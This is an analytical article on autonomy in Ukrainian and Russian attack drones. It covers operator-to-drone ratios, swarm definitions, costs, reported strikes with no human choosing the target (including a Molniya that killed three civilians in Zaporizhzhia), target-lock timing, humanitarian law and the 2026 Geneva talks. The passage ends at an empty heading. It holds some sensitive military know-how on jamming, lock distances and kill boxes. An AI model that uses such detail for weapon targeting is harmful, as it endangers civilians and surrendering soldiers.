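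Controlling several bombers at once may increase losses. Laktionov's pilots take over by hand when jamming or damage upsets the autopilot, and a pilot who is lining up a strike with one bomber cannot do that for another. If a unit normally loses one bomber in 20 sorties and shared control raises that to one in 10, the unit would need twice as many bombers for the same number of strikes. Nobody appears to have published loss rates for bombers flown singly and in groups, so the actual effect is unknown.

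### The people on the ground

Five bomber crews like the one that Ukrainska Pravda's journalist watched come to 20 people for five drones. Suppose that the software replaces the navigators and leaves one pilot for all five:

- **Five launch sites**, each with its own technician and sapper: 11 people for 5 drones, a crew ratio of 2.2.
- **One launch site**, where one technician and one sapper serve all five: 3 people for 5 drones, a crew ratio of 0.6.

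Crews originally needed four people per drone, so having one operator control five drones saves between a little under half and 85 percent of the people, depending on the number of launch sites. A single site saves the most, but the same two people would have to change batteries and attach bombs to a drone every few minutes when the group returned. Russian drones that followed one bomber home would also find all the crew's aircraft in one place.

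A much larger organisation supports the crews. Laktionov lists a workshop that checks and test-flies each aircraft, technicians who track its maintenance, and explosives engineers who adapt munitions. *Lasar's Group*, a 2025 article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, reports that the unit has 1,300 service members and that 90 to 100 crews prepare drones each night. That is about 14 people for every crew at work, though some will be on leave, in training or flying reconnaissance. If each pilot controlled five bombers, the unit would still need most of these people, and might need more to keep the extra aircraft flying.

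Some units may be short of drones rather than pilots. Laktionov said that Nemesis had fewer drones than people to fly them. A unit in that position gains little from letting one pilot fly five drones. By August 2026, however, Euromaidan Press was presenting the shift to autonomy as an answer to Ukraine's manpower shortage, so the balance between drones and pilots may have changed or may differ between units.

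### Whether Ukraine uses swarms

Some writers agree about what Ukrainian crews do but disagree about whether to call it swarming. In July 2026 Robert Tollast of RUSI, who prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform", saw no use of swarms in Ukraine on any meaningful scale. In September the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) published an article by Fink and Westlake with the line that Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems".

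Alex Fink and James Westlake, who wrote the CEPA article, both have a commercial interest in the answer. Gill (2026), in *Swarmer CEO Says Legacy Defense 'Unlikely' To Match Upstarts*, identifies Fink as Swarmer's chief executive. Westlake runs the British office of Molfar Intelligence, according to Molfar's *Our Intelligence Team*, and Molfar announced a partnership with Swarmer in June 2026. The article discloses much of this, stating that "we develop these systems" and describing the partnership. It also names competing products from Auterion and Helsing.

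Tollast reserves the word "swarm" for groups of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations on their own. A Ukrainian specialist told him this was "the holy grail". Fink and Westlake describe a less demanding arrangement, which they mostly call "coordinated autonomy", in which one operator supervises several systems that navigate, exchange information and divide tasks. Their text is also more cautious than the line above it, as they write that Ukraine is "developing this model in combat".

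Swarmer's usual three-drone missions count as a swarm under CEPA's definition if the software works as the officer who flew them said. By Tollast's standard they are at most a small step toward one, because the drones decide which of them bombs first but a person sets the task. The five bombers of Lasar's Group are not a swarm under either definition, since no published account describes them exchanging information and the pilot handles each in turn. The Da Vinci Wolves' cargo drones are not a swarm either, because the system calculates their routes in advance so that they do not collide.

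Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a blog post by Artem Veselov, separates three cases that look alike from the ground. In a salvo, many drones fly pre-programmed routes at the same time, as in Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones. In the second case, drones follow a synchronised plan without communicating. In a swarm, drones exchange information and reassign targets when some drones are lost. Veselov finds elements of swarm behaviour in Swarmer's system but concludes that neither side has reached swarm warfare at scale. His account of the facts is close to Tollast's, and his definition of a swarm is close to Fink and Westlake's.

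Scale is the only part of the dispute that evidence could settle. Swarmer's total of more than 100,000 missions is not enough, because it probably includes many single-drone flights. Swarmer could presumably use its own logs to count the missions in which two or more drones divided tasks after launch, and that count would show whether Tollast's "meaningful scale" is near.

How many drones one person can handle depends partly on whether each needs separate commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on how one operator can command an offensive swarm, notes that when robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. Giving one command to several robots spreads that effort, so the operator can control more of them. Citing earlier work, the paper puts the number of robots an operator can command at once at eight to twelve. Tollast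 mentions a 2007 study that predicted a limit of five vehicles even with perfect autonomy, and adds that one person can control 100 drones today. That is possible when one command launches them all along planned routes, but not if the operator has to examine 100 targets.

Coordination between the drones therefore saves the operator attention mainly when several of them attack the same target. An operator sending three bombers against one trench has one target to check, but an operator sending five against five separate vehicles has five, and checking each one properly will take about as long whether or not the drones coordinate.

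### What autonomy costs

Chulyk estimated that an FPV drone that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, and that a piloted night FPV with automatic lock costs about $700. At those prices, the autonomous drone can cost less per hit only where piloted drones usually fail. Even if the autonomous drone never missed, the $700 drone would match its cost per hit with a hit rate of 23 to 35 percent. Jakub Jajcay's team reached 43 percent without any lock.

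Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV can replace up to ten simpler drones in hard missions, which would be those where piloted drones succeed about one time in ten. Ten of the $700 drones would cost $7,000, and the autonomous one would be cheaper even if it missed half the time. It would also save labour, since ten flights at the 15 minutes each that Jajcay's team needed would occupy three people for two and a half hours. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which sells lock-on modules, would rather add them to cheap existing drones. Each company recommends the approach it sells, but both could be right about different targets.

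Some automation adds work. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in the Nemesis brigade, told Oboronka that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people. Presumably somebody still has to load the robot, drive it out, keep it running and recover it. Lesin warned against autonomy for its own sake. If the software that frees one pilot needs two technicians, a unit can have each pilot control more drones and still need more people per drone.

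### The reports side by side

Of the sources in the table, only Jajcay and the officer who used Swarmer's software described their own missions, but the officer's figure of eight came from other units. The others spoke for a manufacturer or a government, or repeated another outlet's reporting.

| Report | Drones per operator | Operator's part in the strike | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV strike | 1 | recognises the target and steers to impact | Jajcay, about his own team |
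| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | probably 1 | steers towards an assigned aircraft; software may have finished some attacks | Ukraine's president and security service |
| Swarmer's software, 2024–2025 | usually 3, up to 8 | marks a target zone and gives the command to engage; software settles which drone drops its bombs, and when | Ukrainian officer, in the Wall Street Journal |
| Lasar's Group bombers, August 2026 | up to 5 | connects for a few minutes to line up each strike | Euromaidan Press, retelling Oboronka |
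| Sine Engineering's reconnaissance drones, August 2026 | "several" | no strike; turns the camera | the maker, in Euromaidan Press |
| Hydra fibre-optic drones, September 2026 | up to 5 | probably steers one drone at a time while the others wait | the maker, 3DTech |
| Da Vinci Wolves' cargo drones, November 2026 | not given | no strike; flies the final minutes by hand | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |

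## 2024–2026: reported attacks in which no person chose the target

The pilots of Lasar's Group spend only a few minutes on each bomber, but they see each target before they hit it. Since 2024, drones on both sides have reportedly also attacked objects that nobody had looked at first. Three cases are public in some detail: a Ukrainian test in 2024, a Russian drone type called the V2U, and a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that killed three civilians. In each case, people decided where to send the drones, and onboard software reportedly selected what to attack there.

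### A one-time test in 2024

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that in a test two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew to an area near the front and attacked whatever their software found. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice with the same title as the article, dates the article to 10 June, so the test took place in about mid-2024. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones were programmed to fly a few kilometres, with a minimum of three.

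The drones sent back no video and received no commands, so nobody could have called off an attack on a medic, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all," and gives the setting's name as "Terminator Mode".

The only account of the results comes from a later flight. Kokhanovskyy said that piloted drones went to look and saw "a couple" of dead soldiers and a truck. The soldiers' deaths could have had other causes, since artillery, mines and ordinary FPV drones were killing people along the whole front in 2024. A picture of the same ground just before the launch would have greatly strengthened the case that the ten drones were responsible. If three different drones hit the two soldiers and the truck, three of the ten succeeded, which is at the bottom of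 the 30 to 50 percent range that a Ukrainian official gave for most FPV units that summer. The other seven may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the piloted drones missed.

Accounts of the test differ on whether the drones were Kokhanovskyy's own. AVbrief writes that "his aircraft" did the killing and that his company has not repeated the trial. The Ukrainian outlet dev.ua calls him a co-owner of the company Aero Center and says only that a test took place. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) describes him as a drone maker and technology supplier. He said "we just launch it", but "we" could mean his company, the unit he supplies or Ukraine's forces in general. He is best described as an industry insider who knew of the test. His company may well have supplied the drones, but AVbrief's wording is weak evidence of this.

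The disagreement about the place is smaller. Small Wars Journal puts the test near Bakhmut, while AVbrief mentions only the front lines. A short flight towards the front "near Bakhmut" makes sense, because Russia had taken the city in 2023 and by mid-2024 the fighting was around Chasiv Yar, some 10 kilometres to the west. Small Wars Journal also reports two dead soldiers, which is more exact than Kokhanovskyy's "a couple".

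These articles all retell the same interview, so they do not corroborate one another. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the subject, since Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to change its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. However, he called it a one-time test and did not claim that it led to anything, which makes it seem less likely that he invented the story to promote his business.

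Even if he is right, it is hard to establish that this was the first time. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not say clearly whether they had killed anyone that way.

### The V2U

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and image recognition. An operator can also fly it by hand over the mobile-phone network.

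That link makes the V2U harder to classify than Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters. An operator could steer a V2U all the way to its target, much as the SBU's operators flew their drones over Russian phone networks in Operation Spiderweb. The operator could also let the software search for a target while watching and able to step in. Or the drone could fly out of coverage and attack with nobody watching. If HUR's description is right, the V2U meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system even on flights where an operator steers it to its target, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do.

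HUR described a type of drone, not a particular attack. To show that a V2U had picked its own target on a particular flight, investigators would need a record of whether the mobile link was up, what commands came through it, and when the software marked an object.

Some reports also describe V2Us flying in coordinated groups. Seeing several together does not establish coordination, because a salvo on pre-programmed routes can look the same from the ground. Evidence of coordination would be messages passing between the drones, or a drone changing its target after another had hit it. The mobile network could carry such messages, and drones could also track their neighbours by camera, without leaving a radio trace. Until someone publishes such evidence, it is safer to say that V2Us have flown in groups than that they have worked as a swarm.

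### Molniyas without antennas

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. An operator steers the ordinary version through an antenna. On 1 July 2026 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov published a photograph of one that had struck a Ukrainian site and had no control antenna. Beskrestnov, who advises the defence minister, is better known as Flash or Flesh, the name under which he reported the intercepted Russian target-lock video of January 2024. *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) quotes him as saying that the drone had "only a camera and a computer".

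Two days later Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia had begun deploying the new version there on a mass scale. The numbers published so far are much smaller than "mass" suggests. *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (sUAS News, 2026) says that Russian crews typically launched up to ten at various times of day. If that means ten a day, it is a fortieth of the 400 daily FPV attacks that Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps reported in its area at the busiest times. The sUAS News article prominently names the interceptor drones that shot down the Molniyas and reads like their maker's publicity, but its dates fit the other reports. It places the first interceptions in late June, and Ukrainian officials say the Russian tests over Zaporizhzhia began in May.

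Many Ukrainian detectors work by picking up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Kyiv Post warned that the new Molniyas, which lack an antenna, might evade these detectors, and soldiers cited by sUAS News called the drones hard to detect. Jammers aimed at the control link are also useless because the drones have no such link.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July a drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone had been a Molniya flying without an operator. Its sources were Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage.

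Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, explains how the experts think such a drone works. Before launch, an operator programs it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. The drone stays on course by comparing the ground below with terrain images stored in its computer. Near the destination, software searches the camera picture for a kind of object it has learned to recognise, reportedly a propane tank in this case, and steers the drone into it.

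According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone never reached a tank. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software may have recognised the tank correctly but failed to avoid the building. A pilot with a working video link would probably have seen the building and approached from another side, although a successful attack on the petrol station might have killed more people.

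The first official account was different. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported the governor, Ivan Fedorov, as saying that the drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars there. He reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The third victim presumably died later or had not yet been counted. The two accounts of the impact differ only slightly, since an explosion against a neighbouring wall could easily damage cars on the forecourt, and an official speaking within hours would naturally name the station. Photographs of the wall and the crater would show where the drone hit.

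### How strong the inference is

Nobody has published a recording from the drone, so investigators inferred how it had flown from wreckage and from the absence of signals on their receivers. Each finding is evidence about a slightly different claim.

| Finding | What it supports | What else could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for contact with an operator | nobody steered the drone by radio | control through a fibre-optic cable |
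| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | no pilot was receiving video, and the drones did not coordinate by radio | a fibre-optic cable, or a frequency that the receivers did not cover |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin computer | the drone could analyse pictures in flight | navigation by camera to a fixed point, with no search for a target |
| Terrain images stored in the computer | the drone could find its way without a pilot or satellites | the same |
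| Code listing types of object to attack | the drone could pick out a target by itself | a function that the crew had switched off, or that played no part in this flight |

The first two findings are strong evidence that no one was flying the drone. The main alternative is that a pilot controlled it through a fibre-optic cable, but it would be strange for investigators to overlook a spool and kilometres of cable. Beskrestnov's description of the earlier Molniya, with only a camera and a computer aboard, rules out a spool on that drone.

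A drone that used stored images to fly to a point on a map, with no ability to recognise anything, would also have no antenna, send no signals and carry a small computer, and it might have hit the same wall. These features and the flight are therefore weak evidence that software chose the target, and the case depends on the code. Freely available recognition programs usually come ready to identify everyday things such as people, cars and trucks, so a category for propane tanks would mean that somebody had trained the software for this kind of target.

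It is less clear which drone the code came from. According to Ukrainian officials cited by Meduza, the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so experts could read its images and code. Tom's Hardware says that investigators recovered such computers both from this attack and from test drones that had come down intact. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions Jetson computers only in the wreckage of other drones. The newspaper's reporters photographed two Molniyas that Ukrainian officials showed them, each with a computer inside. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

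Outsiders have therefore seen that Russia was flying Molniyas with these computers, but they rely on Ukrainian officials for what was in the fatal one. The officials have an interest in the story, but the evidence is consistent, and the drones without antennas had been found before anyone died. The drone very likely flew without a pilot and was likely built to find its own aiming point. It is unknown whether its software had already picked out a tank when it hit the wall. A log of the last seconds would show this, if the computer kept one and it survived. Independent experts could check the rest if the code were published.

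Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin. It denied selling the product in Russia, and said that resellers offer it widely and that it cannot trace each unit afterwards. This confirms the hardware but does not establish what software it ran. The computer costs a few hundred dollars and is sold for civilian robots, and a weapon that contains one does not necessarily choose targets. HUR reported on 12 August that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. According to the markings, it dated from March 2025, long after Western governments had tightened their export restrictions.

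Neither Meduza's summary nor The Insider's includes a response from Russia. A Russian explanation of why the petrol station was attacked and what the crew had programmed would be directly relevant, though a denial without evidence would carry limited weight.

Reports differ on what made the attack a first. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who published a study of Ukrainian drone autonomy in 2025, made the narrowest claim, that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which would cover soldiers too. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, suggests that it may be the first time Russia has deployed such a drone at all, but HUR's description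 of the V2U a year earlier makes that doubtful. The evidence can support only Bondar's claim, because deaths of soldiers at the front are much harder to document than an explosion in a city, where investigators can collect the wreckage.

### What people still chose

One could argue that people did choose the target in Zaporizhzhia, since operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, a fixed target. On this view, the software chose only the point to aim at, much as a cruise missile uses a stored picture to find the right part of a building. The Tom's Hardware report that the drone selected its "final aim point" on board supports this view.

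The objection is partly right. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters were assigned an area but no particular object, so the software controlled everything from the first sighting to the explosion, while the Molniya had far fewer possible targets. But a missile that matches a stored picture is meant to hit one place, whereas a drone that recognises propane tanks will attack any propane tank. The software's choice matters most when something has already gone wrong with the part that people planned. If the Molniya's navigation had drifted by a few streets, it might have dived at a gas tank behind someone's house, and nobody could have corrected it.

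These attacks also differ from target lock, in which a drone follows an object that a pilot has seen and marked. The people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone knew the place, perhaps from satellite images, but nobody saw what was there that day, and they could not have known who was sheltering beside the apartment building. The term multi-drone control does not fit the group of about six either, because one operator needs some link to several drones to direct them. The legal question of who is responsible for such an attack starts with the people who picked a petrol station in a city.

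Ukraine is working on similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets on their own. Meduza says there are no reports of deaths from these systems. Small Wars Journal describes a rule against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and it is unclear how the tests fit with it. The forces may have an exemption for trials, or a person may still approve each strike. It is also unclear how the rule applies to the mid-range drones that the defence ministry described in June 2026, whose software marks its own targets.

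### No operator to run out of

Once drones need no attention in flight, the fan-out formula gives no upper bound on how many one operator can handle. Preparation still takes time, but a crew can load routes and images the day before and copy one plan to a whole group. The number of drones in the air at once then depends on how many drones, launchers and people to launch them are available, and how many useful places there are to send them.

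The reported attacks used far fewer drones than removing the operator would allow. The test in 2024 involved ten drones, the group over Zaporizhzhia had about six, and Russian crews launched the new Molniyas in tens at most. Ukrainian crews have reportedly kept control of groups nearly as large. Russia could have sent six drones at once under human control, using six pilots. More likely reasons for removing the operator are jamming and the warning that a radio link gives defenders.

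Using these drones in larger numbers would probably require better software first. An FPV pilot who sees a drone clip a tree can fly the next one higher, but a crew that sends a hundred drones without video learns nothing from the ninety that miss unless another drone is watching, as Kokhanovskyy's piloted drones were after his test. The crew that launched the Molniyas on 6 July could have learned only from other drones or the news that one had hit an apartment building.

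## What the operator still decides in each kind of strike

The crew that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia chose a place and launched the drone. After that, nobody could watch it, steer it or stop it. An ordinary FPV pilot can do all three until the video feed cuts out. Most strikes in this war fall between these two cases, and the table compares five kinds.

| Kind of strike | Who picks the object | Who picks the moment | Who can call it off | When a person last saw the target |
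|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted to impact | commander or pilot | pilot | pilot, while the link lasts | at impact, or when the video fails |
| Target lock | pilot | pilot, by locking on | pilot, while the link lasts | at impact if the link holds, otherwise up to a minute before |
| Several bombers, with the pilot lining up each strike | commander or pilot | pilot | pilot, until the bombs leave the drone | at release, seconds before impact |
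| Target zone given to a group | operator or software | software | operator, if a stop command gets through | when the operator confirmed the target, or never |
| No operator after launch | software, within a place that people chose | software | nobody | before launch, if at all |

Some entries are uncertain. With target lock, software that adjusts the pilot's mark may in effect determine which object is targeted. With a target zone, what the operator decides depends on whether Swarmer's "command to engage" comes before or after the operator has seen a trench. A bomber pilot can also release without a picture.

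### From the last look to the explosion

After the lock, the time a drone flies with nobody able to stop it depends on where the link fails:

time without control = distance left when the link fails ÷ speed

At 120 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 33 metres a second. The table shows the worst case, in which the link fails at the moment of lock. Its distances are the ones manufacturers and CSIS have published for target lock.

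| Distance at lock | Time to impact | Distance a person walks in that time | Distance a car covers at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 15 s | 21 m | 210 m |
| 1 km | 30 s | 42 m | 420 m |
| 2 km | 60 s | 83 m | 830 m |

A heavy warhead that slows the drone to 60 kilometres an hour doubles the times in the table. But the drone will often fly alone for less time than the table shows. Portable jammers reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on at a kilometre, in clear view of the pilot's antenna, might keep its link until the last 300 metres and fly alone for nine seconds. In that case the operator loses no control by locking on from farther away. The drone flies alone for the full 30 seconds when a stronger jammer or a line of trees cuts the link just after the lock.

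If a drone hits fifteen seconds after lock, a soldier has time to drop his rifle and raise both hands, or a medic to reach a man lying beside a truck. A civilian car 200 metres away at lock can be next to the truck at impact. With a minute between lock and impact, a car can arrive from 800 metres away, well outside the picture in which the pilot marked the target.

Wounded soldiers may be the most common problem. Most of Jakub Jajcay's sorties went against targets that another weapon had already hit, and one team in the Khartiia brigade switched on its targeting software only after the first hit. Survivors are likely to be climbing out of a vehicle at that moment. Soldiers can also surrender to a drone. A CSIS study describes a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldier, until he surrendered.

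Piloting the drone to impact recovers only part of this time, because the pilot sees detail only near the end. On a camera whose picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 100 degrees, a standing man 1.7 metres tall is two or three pixels high at 500 metres and about 25 at 50 metres. The pilot might recognise raised hands a second and a half before impact, and would need perhaps half a second of that to react. A reconnaissance drone with a zoom lens can show the change earlier, if its operator is watching and can warn the pilot. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can also fly slowly and stop to look.

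The pilot can hover and look before dropping a bomb, but nobody can recall it after that. A bomb dropped from 100 metres falls for about four and a half seconds.

With a target zone, minutes may pass between the operator's approval and the first possible release. If two bombers wait a kilometre behind the reconnaissance drone and then fly in at 60 kilometres an hour, the interval is at least a minute. Under a standing order given before a long flight, it can exceed half an hour.

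A maker could program a target-lock drone to break off its attack when it loses its link to the operator, but then any jammer would defeat it. If the drone keeps attacking without the link, a jammer working beside a soldier who tries to surrender blocks the operator's abort command, the only signal that could spare him.

### What the law asks of an attacker

Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the main treaty rules on attacks in wars between states. Article 48 requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. Article 41 protects soldiers who clearly show that they intend to surrender, or who are incapacitated by wounds, provided they do not fight on or try to escape.

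Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low. An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

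The duty to cancel depends on what "becomes apparent", and nothing can become apparent to a crew with no picture. The law is therefore better read as giving more weight to the earlier duties. If the crew knows that it will be unable to cancel, it has to verify more before launch and consider whether a weapon that someone could still stop was available. Under a narrow reading, the duty to cancel would bind a pilot with a fibre-optic cable but not the people who launched the Molniyas, which would reward an army for attacking without a picture.

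Armies have long used weapons they cannot call back after firing. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute, as long as a drone takes to reach a target it locked onto from 2 kilometres away. The shell lands near where the gunners aimed, but a drone locked onto a truck follows it, so the drone can still hit the truck if it moves, and will also follow it into a crowded market.

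The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting these treaties, has asked states since 2021 to adopt new binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It wants to ban such weapons when their effects are too unpredictable, and to ban their use against people. It would allow the rest only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within a limited area and period, with a person able to intervene and switch them off in time.

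The ten quadcopters in the 2024 test reportedly killed soldiers, which would break the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people. The Zaporizhzhia strike would break at least two of the proposed rules, because civilians were present and nobody could switch the drone off. The rules might allow a kill box for tanks 35 kilometres behind the front if the area is empty of civilians and the stop command works. They would not allow a kill box for "vehicles", since a lorry is not military by nature. The rules don't cover target lock as long as the drone attacks only what the pilot marked.

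American policy is looser. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every strike. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, the current rules of engagement of the United States and its allies require a person in the "kill chain", but commanders can change those rules without rewriting the directive.

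Under the US definition, a locked FPV drone is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target. The 2012 edition of the directive also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft from picking a new target after losing its link. A module that follows one marked truck would comply, but one that could switch to a neighbouring vehicle after the link failed might not.

### The positions of Russia and Ukraine

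Russia told the UN Secretary-General in a 2024 submission that it sees no convincing reason for immediate bans or restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons, and it rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" as political. It does accept that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and deactivate such a weapon. The measures it lists for reducing risk include continuous monitoring and ending the mission at the operator's command.

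A Molniya without an antenna allows neither. But Russia's submission also says that each state may choose its own forms of control, and it counts limits on the type of target, the area and the duration as control. On that basis, Russia could describe programming a drone to seek propane tanks near one petrol station as a form of human control. The choice of target would be harder to defend, because the same submission rules out using autonomous weapons against civilians.

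The Russian definition may not cover these drones. It applies to a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. A drone that destroys itself on impact could count as ordnance. The V2U might also fall outside the definition because an operator can fly it too.

Ukraine's position is harder to trace to a legal text. CSIS found in 2025 that people still made engagement decisions and that operators could override the software. This matches the stated policy that a human must make any decision to strike, but the finding describes practice rather than law. Without a legal definition of an autonomous weapon, a ban had little legal basis.

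*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, goes further. It states that Ukraine "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception", but cites no law or order. Taken literally, the claim cannot be right, because TFL-1 works in the final stage and units can order drones with it through state procurement.

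The claim may be a garbled version of something true. Ukraine may forbid software from choosing the target at the final stage, which would fit both the stated policy and the use of target lock. Or the rule may cover only interceptor drones, which attack other aircraft, since "interception" usually means that. The first explanation seems more likely, but no published text supports either.

Even the narrower ban would be hard to reconcile with some of Ukraine's newer drones. DroneXL found in 2025 that Ukraine deliberately left the choice of deep-strike targets to people, because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. But the mid-range drones that the defence ministry presented in June 2026 have software that marks targets itself, perhaps without anyone confirming them.

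### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The UN General Assembly decides by vote and, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against and 15 states abstaining.

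In March 2026, the draft before the Geneva expert group called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey later told the group that references to control and judgment in the group's final report created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that interpretation, a drone that loses its link after the lock raises no problem. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told the committee preparing the review conference, according to another United Nations transcript.

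The treaty's seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

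Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him. The news agencies reported the same outcome.

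The member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate". Nothing has changed for crews in Ukraine, and Additional Protocol I remains the main treaty governing their attacks. States that want faster progress would have to work outside the convention, as some observers now suggest, but a treaty made without Russia would not bind the Russian army, which launched the Molniyas.

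### The case for leaving more to software

Developers and officers usually begin by saying that a person sets the target, but this can mean several things. "You set the target and the drones do the rest," Serhii Kupriienko of Swarmer told the Wall Street Journal. This is accurate for target lock, because the pilot saw a particular truck and marked it. In a Swarmer mission, the operator may have confirmed a trench on a screen or selected an area on a map, and in Zaporizhzhia somebody set a petrol station as the target. Only the pilot who marked the truck and the operator who confirmed the trench had looked at what the drones were about to attack.

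Arithmetic supports the claim that target lock means fewer stray hits. If *p* is the hit rate, a crew sends (1 − *p*)/*p* drones astray for each hit. This gives 5.7 stray drones at a hit rate of 15 percent, 1.3 at the 43 percent of Jajcay's team, and 0.3 at the 75 percent that CSIS's figures suggest. Having fewer armed drones fall at random helps people living near the front, even if the improvement is smaller than CSIS's figures suggest.

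But many jammed drones end up in a field, whereas a drone locked onto the wrong vehicle hits it. Nobody has published the number of wrong hits per hundred launches with and without locks, and that comparison is needed to tell whether locks make strikes safer.

Tired pilots also make mistakes. CSIS lists fatigue and stress among the reasons for Ukraine's interest in autonomy, and the states quoted in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) expect AI to make errors less likely than humans do. The *Baba Yaga* operator who dropped a bomb after the video feed had gone dead is a fair example of how judgment suffers by the end of a long night under jamming.

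Target lock helps such a pilot steer, which is probably where exhaustion and jamming reduce accuracy most. It does not help much with recognition. The tired pilot still has to identify a blurred shape, now from 500 metres or a kilometre away, and then loses the closer look that might have corrected a mistake. The states in the UN report also list as dangers excessive trust in AI and automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes. Tired operators seem especially prone to automation bias.

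Russia's submission goes further than most by listing the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the human sources of harm that autonomous weapons can reduce. Those attitudes include hatred, but also the reluctance that stops a pilot from striking a man with his hands up, and a machine has neither. Several states in the UN report worried that AI could leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning. A drone without a pilot leaves no room for either after launch.

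### Approving more than examining

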